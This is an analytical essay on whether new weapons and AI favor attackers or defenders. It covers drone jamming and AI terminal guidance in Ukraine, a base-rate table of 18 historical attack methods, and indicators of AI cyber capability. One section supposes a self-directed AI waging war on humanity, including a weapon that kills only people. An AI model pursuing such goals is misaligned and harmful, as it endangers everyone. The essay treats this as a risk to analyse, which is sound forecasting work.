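The simplest way to counter jamming is to switch to a frequency that the jammer does not cover. The American company Skydio learned this in 2022, when its X2 drones, which used fixed frequencies, struggled against Russian jamming. By 2024, the company had visited Ukraine more than 30 times while developing a more resistant model.

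With frequency hopping, the transmitter and the drone switch channels together in an order the enemy does not know, so the jammer has to spread its power over all of them. In the example above, a jammer covering 20 channels would put a twentieth of its power into each, so it would overpower the pilot's signal from up to about 2.2 kilometers away instead of 10. Hopping lets a drone get much closer to its target, but doesn't protect it over the last few hundred meters.

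Frequency hopping was still rare on FPV drones in mid-2025 because it costs more. Jajcay's team used cheap analog radios, and as many as a dozen teams shared a handful of frequencies, sometimes waiting half an hour for a free one.

### Fiber-optic cable

A drone that trails a thin glass cable has no radio link to jam. Russia first used such drones on a large scale in August 2024, after Ukrainian troops crossed into its Kursk region, according to *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026). The Ukrainians there depended on a single supply road, lost 25% more vehicles than Russia, and withdrew in March 2025. Sutea credits the drones with a large part in this, though Russia also attacked with troops and other weapons.

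Ukraine caught up by mid-2025. Its forces received 374,000 fiber-optic drones that year, according to Defense Ministry figures in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). That is about an eighth of the nearly three million FPV drones that the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) says Ukraine made in 2025. The ministry delivered about 344,000 more in under four months of 2026, nearly three times the 2025 monthly rate. The weapon has also spread to other wars. RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Hezbollah has adopted it and that cables can be as long as 50 kilometers.

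The cable can snag on trees, and the drone can't circle or double back without tangling it. In 2025 a drone with 10 kilometers of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one. Cable has since become scarce. In EMPR.media's *Ukraine Unveils AI FPV Drone That Hits Without Signal*, the head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes guidance modules, says the shortage is pushing units toward drones that steer themselves. The company profits from that shift, but the ministry also reports sharp swings in component prices.

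### Software for the last stretch

With automated terminal guidance, the pilot flies toward the target, marks it on the screen and flips a switch. Software then follows the target in the camera image and steers the drone into it, even if the link to the pilot fails. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reports that The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module takes over for the last 400 to 500 meters.

That distance is just beyond the reach of portable jammers. A jammer that covers 250 meters would need four times the power to cover 500, and 16 times to cover a kilometer. CSIS reports that some recognition software already locks on from about a kilometer in combat. A stronger jammer also interferes more with its own side's radios. But wide-area jamming can cut the link before the pilot finds a target to lock on to. Another Ukrainian system, the VGI-9, partly solves this problem by holding the drone's height, speed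 and direction until it leaves the jammed area.

The idea took about two years to become common. By February 2024, both sides claimed to be using AI to help drones hit targets, though CNAS (2024) thought the use was probably limited. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it built. Pilots have used the TFL-1 module in combat since March 2025, according to a Ukrainian colonel quoted by DroneXL (2026). In September 2025, the drone maker Vyriy announced mass production of FPV drones with the module (Litnarovych, UNITED24 Media).

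The Fourth Law then predicted that most front-line drones would have such systems within six to nine months, or by June 2026. DroneXL reported in July 2026 that dozens of units were using the TFL-1. That is wide use, but it does not show that most drones had it. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates the first large-scale use on FPV drones to 2025. Fixed-wing drones that attack supply convoys farther back followed in spring 2026.

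### Hit rates with and without guidance

The published figures disagree widely, and many come from people with something to sell.

| Source of the figure | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Jajcay's team, 2024–25, all sorties flown | 43% | none used |
| CSIS interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and companies, published 2025 | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Early trials of the TFL-1, 10 launches | not given | 100% |
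| Nemesis brigade, first 20 combat uses of the TFL-1 | not given | about 50% |
| The Fourth Law's chief executive, 2025 | not given | 2 to 4 times as effective |

UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* gives the trial and brigade results, and Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones* gives the company's estimate. The trials are weak evidence of the module's accuracy, because a module that hits three times in four would still hit ten out of ten in about one of every 18 such trials. The Nemesis result is the only count from combat with guidance, and with just 20 uses, the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

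Jajcay's numbers imply that guidance could have raised that team's hit rate from 43% to at most 68%, or about 1.6 times, by defeating jamming. This assumes that it saved every drone lost to jamming or interference, 37% of sorties, and that those drones then hit as often as the rest. A gain of two to four times is therefore more plausible for less skilled pilots. CSIS's interviewees said that most cheap FPV missions succeeded only 10 to 15% of the time, while highly skilled operators reached 30 to 50%. Guidance also cuts training to a day or less, so an army short of good pilots has more to gain from it.

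How much guidance lowers the cost per hit depends heavily on which hit rates are right. If a drone costs $500 and guidance adds 10% to its price, raising the hit rate from 15% to 75% cuts the cost per hit from about $3,300 to about $730. Raising it from 43% to 50% cuts the cost per hit only from about $1,160 to $1,100.

Experienced pilots are less enthusiastic about automatic lock. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling 2025), a RUSI study, quotes a weapons officer in a Ukrainian drone regiment who says that pilots with a working video feed would never use it, because against most targets it causes "a massive reduction in effectiveness." It works better on objects with a regular outline, such as air defense systems, antennas and other drones. CSIS likewise found that drones using automatic guidance usually hit the tank but not necessarily its weakest point. The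 software's hit rate understates its value if pilots use it only after losing the link, since those are the hardest missions, and overstates its value if they save it for vehicles in the open.

Official totals do not yet show a jump in hits per drone. Ukraine's Defense Ministry counted 819,737 successful drone strikes in 2025 (*Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores*, Kyiv Post, 2026) and more than 800,000 targets hit in 2026 by June 22 (*Ukrainian drones have struck over 800,000 Russian assets in 2026 so far*, Oliynyk, 2026), so hits came about twice as fast. But drone contracts in the first half of 2026 were also worth twice as much as a year earlier, according to the Kyiv Independent (2026). Most of the increase in hits may therefore come from flying more drones, although the comparison is rough because prices rose and the mix of drones changed.

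### Defenses that do not depend on jamming

Nets, shotguns and lasers work as well against drones that steer themselves or are controlled by cable as against radio-controlled ones. Watling found that forces can easily protect fixed positions from FPV drones. Ukrainian gunners dig their howitzers into tree lines behind mesh screens, which they open only to fire. Both armies also hang nets over supply roads. Suitably modified tanks can survive 10 to 15 hits with damage that crews can repair. At Jajcay's hit rate, 15 hits take about 35 drones. Those drones cost about $17,500, much less than a tank, but the attackers must get all 35 to the tank before it moves on.

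Soldiers also shoot drones down, and increasingly ram them with other drones. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported neutralizing more than 43,000 short-range drones in October 2026. Ukraine does not publish how many Russia launched, so there is no interception rate like the one for Shaheds. ISW estimates that Russia made about two million FPV drones in 2025, or about 167,000 a month. If Russia launched that many in October, Ukraine stopped about a quarter of them. The real share is probably lower, because Russian production has likely grown and the 43,000 may include other kinds of small drone.

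Lasers take a few seconds to burn through each drone and work poorly in fog or rain. Israel said in 2025 that its lasers had shot down dozens of Hezbollah drones, but the interception rate can't be calculated without the number of misses. Microwave weapons disable electronics across a wide beam, so they can stop several drones at once. In August 2025 the American company Epirus brought down 49 drones with one pulse at a demonstration in Indiana. The company ran that test itself, and it is weak evidence of results in combat, where the enemy can shield its drones' electronics or attack the weapon, which is large and hard to hide.

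Attacking the pilots is another way to stop the drones. Pilots have to stay still while flying, and Watling notes that the enemy can find even those who use cables. This has pushed pilots back, and most FPV kills now occur within three kilometers of the forward Ukrainian positions. Justin Bronk of RUSI told Forces News that Russian attacks on operators' hiding places killed more of them in the summer of 2025. Autonomous guidance over the last 500 meters does not remove the danger to pilots, since someone still has to fly the drone to that point.

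### Autonomy for the defender

Kallenborn points out in *Swords and Shields* that most autonomous weapons so far have been defensive, such as warship guns that fire at incoming missiles by themselves and tank systems that destroy incoming rockets. Defensive weapons can also be cheaper, because they don't have to move and their owners know the ground in advance. Defenders can also arrange that ground to confuse the attacker's software. CSIS describes inflatable tanks and fake guns that fool both software and people, which forces Ukrainian companies to keep retraining their models.

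Aiming at a drone may be easier for software than finding a soldier in a trench. A drone has a clear outline against the sky, which fits the pilots' view that automatic lock works well on other drones. CSIS reports that recognition software made gun turrets much more precise. But by early November 2026 Ukraine's private air defense units had destroyed just over 60 targets with automated turrets, while the country's air defenses as a whole stopped more than 8,000 drones and missiles in October alone. As of 2025, The Fourth Law was only planning its sentry drones, which would watch the sky above a trench and launch themselves at attackers.

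### Swarms

In a true swarm, drones communicate, make decisions and adapt together. CSIS found in 2025 that Ukraine had tried this only in small experiments. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people steered all the machines remotely. A few Ukrainian units have since used software that lets a handful of drones divide up a bombing task.

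In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard describes the present stage as "task-level autonomy," meaning tracking, assisted navigation and terminal guidance. In September 2026, the Ukrainian news agency УНН reported in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* that AI still could not fully replace the operator.

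Swarms would be harder to stop because their drones could arrive all at once. Suppose a laser can hit drones within a kilometer and needs five seconds for each. A drone flying at 100 kilometers per hour crosses that kilometer in 36 seconds, so the laser can stop seven drones that arrive together. If 20 drones come one minute apart, it stops them all, but if they come together, 13 get through. Today such an attack would need about 20 pilots on 20 clear channels, which is hard to arrange. Software that let one person launch all 20 would remove that limit. Swarms would also change which defenses are worth buying, because a microwave weapon can disable several drones at once and so would be much less weakened by a simultaneous attack.

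### Have drones changed war?

*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022), the best-known case against a drone revolution, describes air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding, in which drones remain vulnerable and need costly support, and the other side can hide its forces. Calcara and colleagues tested this on the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. But as their shorter article *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology* (2022) makes clear, the argument concerned large drones that fly for many hours at medium altitude, not $500 weapons that an army can lose by the thousand. Biddle (2023) argues that armies adapt to new weapons by dispersing and hiding. His argument covers small drones better but predates cable and automated guidance.

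Events since then support what both authors say about adaptation. Russian soldiers now advance in groups of two to five, holding thermal sheets away from their bodies to hide their heat. Ukrainian reconnaissance spotted only 23 Russian tanks within 70 kilometers of the front between August 1 and 24, 2025, compared with 470 on the southern part of the front alone in May 2023. Howitzers survive well if their crews hide them, and Ukrainian analysts think drones have destroyed only about half as many Russian guns as officials claim.

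Those who see a revolution in warfare argue that because armies have to hide, they can no longer gather enough force in one place to break through. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Zagorodnyuk, Carnegie, 2026) argues that a revolution occurs when established ways of fighting stop working, whether or not the old weapons remain in use. Watling describes a contested zone about 15 kilometers wide and a belt of roughly 30 kilometers in which Ukraine can systematically hit Russian forces. Ukraine's defense minister said in 2026 that older artillery shells lacked the range to reach their targets from outside the dangerous zone (Petrov, *Ukrainian Defence Minister outlines UAV interception gains and capability shortfalls*).

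Drones' share of the damage has also risen. In mid-2025 Jajcay accepted estimates that drones caused 60 to 70% of battlefield casualties. The Australian Army Research Centre gives about 80%, and in June 2026 the defense minister credited drones with more than 90% of Russian losses. These figures cover different things, and drones get extra credit because they film their own hits. Most of Jajcay's missions struck targets that a mortar or another drone had already hit, so the final FPV strike can get credit for damage done by an earlier one. Ukrainian units also earn points for confirmed drone hits, which they can spend on equipment. These biases probably don't explain the whole rise, and if correcting for them lowered the share from 80% to 60%, drones would still cause most casualties.

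A high share also partly reflects Ukraine's shortages. Watling reports that Ukraine relied on drones to make up for a lack of soldiers and other weapons, and that senior drone officers therefore consider its use of FPV drones very inefficient. Russia sends poorly trained infantry and often fails to exploit the openings it creates, which gives some support to Salinas and LeVay's view that poor maneuver explains much of the stalemate.

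Zagorodnyuk and Watling agree that drones have so far mostly helped defenders, because attackers have to move and moving troops are easy to see. Skeptics cited in the Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* add that drones cannot take or hold territory. The robots at Lyptsi destroyed Russian positions, but the surviving robots then went back behind Ukrainian lines.

Attackers can still succeed across ground watched by drones. Some Ukrainian units first cut a position off from supplies, then jam and shell it before sending in armored vehicles. Two of their commanders put losses at 5 to 10% in successful attacks that used these methods, against up to 50% in failed assaults that didn't. Comparing successful attacks with failed ones exaggerates the benefit of the methods, but the figures show that some attacks succeed with bearable losses.

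Drones can also help an attacker by cutting off the defender's supplies. In Kursk, Ukraine was the defender, and Russian drone attacks on its only supply road helped drive it out. In August 2025 ISW reported that Russian drones were hitting two or three Ukrainian vehicles a day on a highway near Pokrovsk, so soldiers had to carry supplies in on foot. Ukraine's longer-range guided drones have been hitting Russian convoys since the spring of 2026. As drones' range grows, a defender with few supply roads may lose the advantage that drones give to troops who stay put.

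## What base rate do the past cases support?

Within five years, defenders countered about half of the attack methods whose outcome is known, or a little over 40% after allowing for ongoing contests. This is a base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurred in a defined set of comparable past cases. Because there are only 18 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about a fifth to two thirds.

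### The cases

Each row of the table is one method of attack. A new version gets its own row only if defenders had countered the previous one. Jet-powered drones therefore have their own row. FPV drones on fiber-optic cable share a row with other FPV drones, and AI agents that attack newly patched flaws share one with other attacks on patched flaws. Daylight bombing has two rows because Britain stopped it and Germany did not. Intercontinental missiles have no row because no state has fired one in war.

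| Attack method | First large-scale use | Countermeasure | Lag | Countered? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airships over Britain | 1915 | Early warning, incendiary bullets | Just over 1.5 years | Yes | Slow and flammable |
| Day bombers over Britain | 1917 | Fighters under central control | A few months (and again in 1940) | Yes | Warning let fighters reach them |
| Night bombers over Britain | 1940 | Fighters with their own radar | Over 3 years | Yes | Losses of up to 10% of sorties |
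| Day bombers over Germany | 1943 | Fighters | War ended after 2 years | No | Escorts revived the raids |
| V-1 flying bomb | 1944 | Radar-aimed guns on the coast | 2 months | Yes | Straight flight, new equipment on order |
| Ballistic missiles | 1944 | Interceptors such as Patriot | 82 years so far | No | Speed, cost, scarce interceptors |
| Israeli strike aircraft | 1967 | Dense missile and gun defenses | 6 years, then restored | No | Decoys and jamming in 1982 |
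| Memory corruption | 1988 | Built-in protections | 38 years so far | No | Attackers combine several flaws |
| Phishing and stolen passwords | Mid-1990s | Security keys | About 30 years so far | No | Most organizations don't require them |
| Worms | 2001 | Firewall on by default | 3 years | Yes | One company protected its users |
| Attacks on patched flaws | 2001 | Patches | 25 years so far | No | Slow installation |
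| Account theft on open Wi-Fi | 2010 | Encryption of whole sites | About 3 years | Yes | Site owners protected their users |
| Ransomware | 2013 | Backups | 13 years so far | No | Payments fund more attacks |
| Compromised suppliers | 2017 | No general one | 9 years so far | No | Customers bear most of the harm |
| GPS-guided rockets | 2022 | Jamming | 4 years so far | Unclear | No hit rates before and after |
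| Propeller-driven attack drones | 2022 | Guns, jamming, interceptor drones | 3.5 years | Yes | Cheap interceptors in large numbers |
| FPV drones | About 2023 | Jamming, nets, guns | Over 3 years so far | No | Cable and guidance defeat jamming |
| Jet-powered attack drones | July 2026 | Fast interceptors, F-16s | 5 months so far | Not yet | Too few interceptors |

Five years after first large-scale use, defenders had countered seven of the 18 methods and failed to counter another seven. The other four have no five-year result because three are too recent and the fourth was used in the war over Germany, which ended before five years had passed.

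### The rule of succession

A raw share from a small sample can mislead. Three successes in three attempts don't prove that the fourth is certain. Laplace's rule of succession corrects for this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. After s successes in n cases, it estimates the chance of success in the next case as

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) describes Laplace's rule as a common tool for estimating base rates. For the 14 cases with a known result, the rule gives 8/16, or 50%. The 95% interval is 27% to 73%, assuming that all possible rates were equally likely before looking at the cases.

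The interval is probably too narrow because it is calculated as if the cases were independent. Britain accounts for four of the seven successes, three of them against the same enemy within four years, so the table may partly reflect how good Britain was at air defense.

Some classifications are also debatable:

| Change to the count | Countered | Cases | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
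| None | 7 | 14 | 50% | 27–73% |
| Worms not countered, since they still hit neglected machines | 6 | 14 | 44% | 21–68% |
| Night bombers not countered either, since Germany's crews had become worse | 5 | 14 | 38% | 16–62% |
| Only GPS-guided rockets change, to countered | 8 | 15 | 53% | 30–75% |

Changing one doubtful case moves the estimate by three to six percentage points, which is small compared with the interval. Ballistic missiles are an exception, because counting them as countered would not change the five-year share, since countering them would have taken decades. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* notes that American-built defenses have intercepted Russian missiles equipped with countermeasures, and asks whether analysts have been too pessimistic. But Ukraine's 8% interception rate this autumn is a good reason not to reclassify them.

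The estimate also depends on how one divides history into cases. Counting the 1917 and 1940 day bombers as separate cases would raise it to 53%. Sevilla and Erdil found a similar problem with dividing time into trials. After ten years without an earthquake, the rule gives a 67% chance of another quiet decade if the decade is one trial, and a 52% chance if each year is a trial.

Sevilla and Erdil use a formula that depends only on elapsed time. If nobody has countered a method in T years, the chance that someone does in the next t years is t / (T + t). For phishing, after about 30 years, the chance in the next five is 14%. For ransomware, after 13 years, it is 28%. Both are much lower than the base rate for a new method, as they should be, because the methods that were easy to counter have already dropped out. The same formula gives jet-powered drones, after five months, a 92% chance of being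 countered within five years. That is far too high, and Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula does badly when the record is short, so the case table is a better guide for new methods.

### Unfinished contests

The unfinished contests are censored cases, meaning that observation stopped before the outcome was known. Dropping them inflates the 50% estimate, because a recent method has a known result only if defenders countered it quickly. Propeller-driven drones, which date from 2022, count as a success for defenders, while FPV drones are excluded because nobody has countered them yet.

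Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, measured this error with 1,000 simulated patients, about 31% of them censored. The true median time to the event was 25. Dropping the censored patients gave an estimate of 22.1, while the Kaplan-Meier method, which counts each patient for as long as they were observed, gave 25.1.

The same method works for the 18 attack methods. Two of them fell within the first few months, leaving 16 of 18. Jet-powered drones then leave the count, because nobody knows what happens after their fifth month. One of the remaining 15 fell next (airships). Day bombers over Germany leave after two years, and four of the remaining 13 fell before the fifth year. The share still not countered after five years is

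16/18 × 14/15 × 9/13 = 57%

so defenders had countered about 43%. The result rises by about two points at most if FPV drones leave the count earlier.

The bombers over Germany need slightly different treatment because censoring assumes the event could still happen later, and Germany could not counter anything after it surrendered. Alligon and colleagues cite a study of transplant patients in which treating deaths as censored, even though patients who have died cannot relapse, raised the estimated five-year risk of relapse from 32% to 52%. For the attack methods, correcting for this only lowers the estimate from 43% to 41%.

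A simpler check is to count only the 14 methods that first appeared more than five years ago, including the bombers over Germany. Defenders countered six of them (43%) in time, and the rule of succession gives 44%, with an interval of 21% to 68%. The best single figure is therefore a little over 40%.

These corrections don't account for cases missing from the table, such as roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Cipher Brief's *Drone Wars* reports that bomb makers changed their triggers within weeks of each new American jammer. Adding the bombs as not countered would lower the 50% estimate to 47%. The table also omits methods that defenders stopped before large-scale use, which would raise the estimate. Nobody has a full list of either kind, so it is unknown whether the estimate is too high or too low.

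### What separates the two groups?

Defenders countered five of the seven air attack methods with a known result, but only two of the seven software methods. The rule of succession gives 67% for air attack and 33% for software. Yet if the two fields had the same true rate, a gap at least this large would still appear about 29% of the time by chance. Explanations for the gap are hypotheses, and so are these five:

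- A defense already in development shortens the lag. It helped against the V-1, but it cannot be enough by itself, because patches, backups and security keys all exist.
- The physics has to allow interception. Among these cases only ballistic missiles show this clearly, and the obstacle has weakened as interceptors improved.
- The people who can stop the attack need a reason to do so. Microsoft and Facebook could each protect their users with one decision, whereas a careless supplier mostly harms its customers.
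- Cheap copying favors whichever side can do it. It helped software makers against worms, but The Cipher Brief notes that designs for roadside bombs spread faster than the American military could field counters.
- An attacker who can adapt will find a replacement. Bombers followed airships, night raids followed day raids, hidden Trojans followed worms, and jets followed propeller-driven drones.

Willingness to act fits the software cases best, but there are exceptions. Microsoft controlled its own code and still could not get rid of memory corruption. Some owners bear the losses but cannot act. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that critical infrastructure can go unpatched for decades because it has to run without interruption or works only with old software.

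Four of the seven defensive successes in the table quickly led attackers to adopt a new kind of attack, so countering a method has often given defenders only a few months of relief.

Five yes-or-no features allow 32 combinations, more than twice the number of cases with a result. Some combination could explain almost any outcome afterward. The features would deserve more confidence if someone used them now to write down predictions for jet-powered and FPV drones, then checked those predictions in five years.

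### Does the balance rarely change?

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, uses long-run totals instead of individual cases and is more reassuring. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyber attacks have neither disappeared nor overwhelmed the internet. Deaths in war per person varied enormously between 1400 and 2013 but show almost no long-run trend, despite the technological revolutions in between. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell about a millionfold without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. Tabarrok suggests that a technology that helps offense may change little overall because most attackers also have to defend themselves. An invader has to hold what it conquers, and a hacker needs good security too. He concludes that anyone who expects AI to upset the balance has a heavy burden of proof.

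O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, replies that deaths do not measure the balance. The balance describes a particular pair of opponents, and a strong defense can raise the death toll by prolonging a war, as it did in the First World War. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, supports this with evidence that European wars were less frequent and less bloody between 1815 and 1914, when offense was stronger, than before the French Revolution. He argues that a strong offense makes total defeat more likely, so leaders who start a war risk losing power. In the formal model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, the welfare of states also first falls and then rises as offense gets stronger. The same amount of harm could therefore occur under two very different balances.

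Totals can also stay stable while the cost of defense rises. *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* gives the example of accurate long-range rifles, which made presidents easier to kill. The Secret Service responded with armored cars and bulletproof glass, so assassinations did not become common, but protecting a president became more expensive.

O'Keefe's more serious objection is that a temporary advantage can be enough. A conquered society does not recover just because its conqueror later loses its edge. No defender in the case table countered a new method within a month of its first large-scale use, and zero successes in 18 cases gives an estimated 5% chance of doing so. If an attack could do permanent damage in weeks, the 43% rate over five years would be nearly irrelevant.

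O'Keefe also notes that wars killing more than 100 people per 100,000 worldwide did not occur before 1600 and have occurred several times a century since. A reader suggested another explanation for this trend: wars used to be local and now involve much of the world at once. The English Civil War, for example, killed about 4.5% of the population but hardly affected the global figure. This possibility makes the trend weaker evidence that technology has become deadlier.

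Tabarrok is right that no past technology has let attackers overwhelm everyone else for good. But the totals cannot show that the balance rarely shifts, and for particular methods it has shifted often, sometimes within months and in both directions. His evidence from biology is the weakest, because cheap sequencing is recent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites a study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage.

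### Survivors and their records

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that observed frequencies understate the risk of catastrophes that would have left nobody to observe them, because historians can only study a past in which humanity survived. If they are right, six centuries without a war that wiped out humanity would be much less reassuring than it looks.

Thomas (2024) disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. Suppose each huge volcanic eruption has a 10% chance of ending all life. A planet with 50 such eruptions in its past would still have life only about once in 200 times, so our being alive is evidence that there were few. But among planets where life survived, the observed number of eruptions tends to understate the true rate. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel, so the historical frequency is a fair estimate. The argument seems right, but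 it assumes that the risk stays constant, so it offers no reassurance about a new technology that raises the risk.

Ordinary survivorship bias still probably makes the case table overstate how well the average defender does. Thomas gives the example of a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack, which would be true even if the diet were unhealthy. The table similarly draws on defenders who lasted long enough to keep good records. Britain and Ukraine counted the aircraft and drones they shot down, but a country that fell in a few days had little chance to.

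### When the attacker is an AI with its own goals

People chose the targets and accepted the losses in all 18 cases. An AI system that attacked in pursuit of its own goals would be a different kind of opponent, and no completed conflict has involved one. With no cases, the rule of succession gives a probability of 50%, which reflects only ignorance. *Limitations of Laplace’s Rule of Succession* warns that this starting point usually overstates the probability of unprecedented events, and recommends using similar past cases where they exist.

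The countermeasures against V-1s, worms, account theft on Wi-Fi and propeller-driven drones would probably still work against an AI attacker, because a propeller-driven drone is just as slow when an AI launches it and a patch closes a flaw whoever is looking for it. The successes against airships and bombers are less certain to transfer, because the defense stopped only part of each raid and won when the attacker could not sustain the losses. An AI with cheap pilotless aircraft might accept such losses. If the three airship and bomber cases count as not countered, the base rate estimate falls from 50% to 31%, with an interval of 12% to 55%.

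Faster attackers could lower the base rate further. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, point out that existing threat frameworks assume human motives, timescales and limits. British gunners needed five weeks to become effective against the V-1, and an attacker that changed its methods every few days would not have given them that time.

Deterrence might also fail. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that a self-directed AI might be impossible to threaten. None of the successes in the table depended on deterrence, so its failure would not change the base rate. But it would weaken the main protection against nuclear missiles, a case the table leaves out.

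Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, explains why a war between AI and humanity might be harder to avoid or limit than a war between states. If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over, fighting is worth only 40% of the prize to either side, and both would do better to split it. To make that bargain, they must roughly agree on their chances and trust each other to keep the deal. Neither is likely when nobody can measure an AI's strength well and that strength may grow quickly. An AI may also have no cities or civilians, so the two sides could lack the shared limits that sometimes keep human wars from escalating. Goldstein's analysis covers AI systems with roughly human-level power. He thinks models of bargaining would not apply to far stronger systems, and the case table would not help much there either.

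Tabarrok's reason for expecting stability is also weaker here. O'Keefe suggests that an AI could use a weapon that threatens only people, such as one that makes the air unbreathable, without needing a defense against it. This works only if the AI no longer depends on human labor, because an AI that killed the people who run its power stations and repair its data centers would lose its own means of operating.

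## Which indicators would show whether AI favors attack or defense?

People directed the attack in every case used to calculate the base rate, so a forecaster also needs to watch what happens as AI spreads. A usable indicator is measurable, regularly published, and hard for either side to manipulate. Its value should also be likely to differ depending on whether AI favors attackers or defenders.

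Many popular statistics don't show which side AI favors. The number of published software flaws rises both when defenders use AI to clean up their code and when careless AI-written code adds new mistakes. The number of attacks that involve AI will rise whichever side gains more, because both sides are adopting it.

Indicator readings also go out of date quickly. In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out an entire cyber attack in the real world. Seven months later, hundreds of AI agents were breaking into PaperCut servers.

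The table lists eight indicators, roughly from the earliest warning to the latest.

| Indicator | What it measures | Reading that favors offense | How early it warns | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access gap | Months between vetted defenders getting an AI capability and anyone being able to download it | Too short for defenders to find, fix and install | Months ahead | Tests disagree, and a release is not an attack |
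| Production of countermeasures | Interceptors built, or machines that update themselves | Grows more slowly than attacks | Months to years ahead | Plans slip, and the stock may suit last year's attack |
| Cost per successful attack against cost of prevention | What each side pays per success | The attacker's cost falls faster | Months ahead | Published prices are per attempt |
| Time to exploit against time to install fixes | Days until attackers use a flaw, and until users are protected | Time to exploit shrinks faster | Weeks to months ahead | A few very early attacks pull down the mean |
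| Leak-through as volume grows | Attacks that get past the defense as launches rise | Grows faster than launches | As it happens | Decoys and official counts |
| Share of flaws exploited as zero-days | How often attackers reach a flaw before its fix | Rises while total attacks hold steady or rise | Months late | Undetected attacks and changing totals |
| Countermeasure lag over successive cycles | Time to counter each new method | Grows relative to the time between new methods | Years late | Unfinished cycles drop out |
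| Realized losses | Money, property and lives lost | Grow faster than the value at risk | A year or more late | Underreporting, or one huge theft |

### Early and late warnings

Lagging indicators change after the harm has happened, and realized losses lag the most. The Verizon study published in 2026 covers breaches up to October 2025, so the months after the release of Claude Mythos Preview should first appear in the 2027 edition. Losses can also stay flat while defense becomes harder. If a bank's fraud losses stay at $10 million a year while its security spending rises from $20 million to $60 million, attackers cost it $70 million a year instead of $30 million. Analysts should therefore count security spending alongside losses.

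One large theft can account for most of a year's total losses. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) discusses "Black October," a burst of critical flaw disclosures that ended with a security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Lambert warns that crypto is a poor place to look for new harm because thefts there were common long before AI. He also takes reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign that the system is working, but responders would also be overstretched if attackers were winning, so a forecaster can learn little about the balance from those reports.

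Leading indicators change before the harm does, and the best known are AI test scores. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how long a human expert would need for the hardest cyber tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it found that the length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded even the faster trend. The scores gave early warning of what followed, but anyone who used them to predict when it would happen would have predicted too late a date twice in half a year.

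A test is also informative only while models get some, but not all, of it right. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on one set of long attack scenarios at the end of 2025, and that closed models were solving some of them a few months later. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored nearly 100% on AISI's tests, so those tests could no longer show how much better the next model was.

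### Why attack tests need a defender

A rise in attack scores shows that attackers could do more against the same defenses. It does not show who gains, because defenders can use the same model. Suppose researchers measured how often break-ins succeed with and without AI on each side and got these invented results:

| | Defender without AI | Defender with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker without AI | 30% | 10% |
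| Attacker with AI | 70% | 35% |

An attack test measures only the left-hand column, where defenders don't use AI and attackers' success rate rises from 30% to 70% when they adopt it. That column applies to a school that never buys the new tools. If both sides adopt AI, the success rate rises only from 30% to 35%. A forecaster needs the success rates with and without AI on each side, plus an estimate of how many defenders use AI.

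Most published tests fill in one cell. Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen cyber tests into an index and found that they mostly measure how well a model builds an exploit for a flaw. AISI's The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to conquer, covers more of an attack. But nobody defends that network, setting off an alarm carries no penalty, and the designers planted a route through it, as UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) points out. (CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

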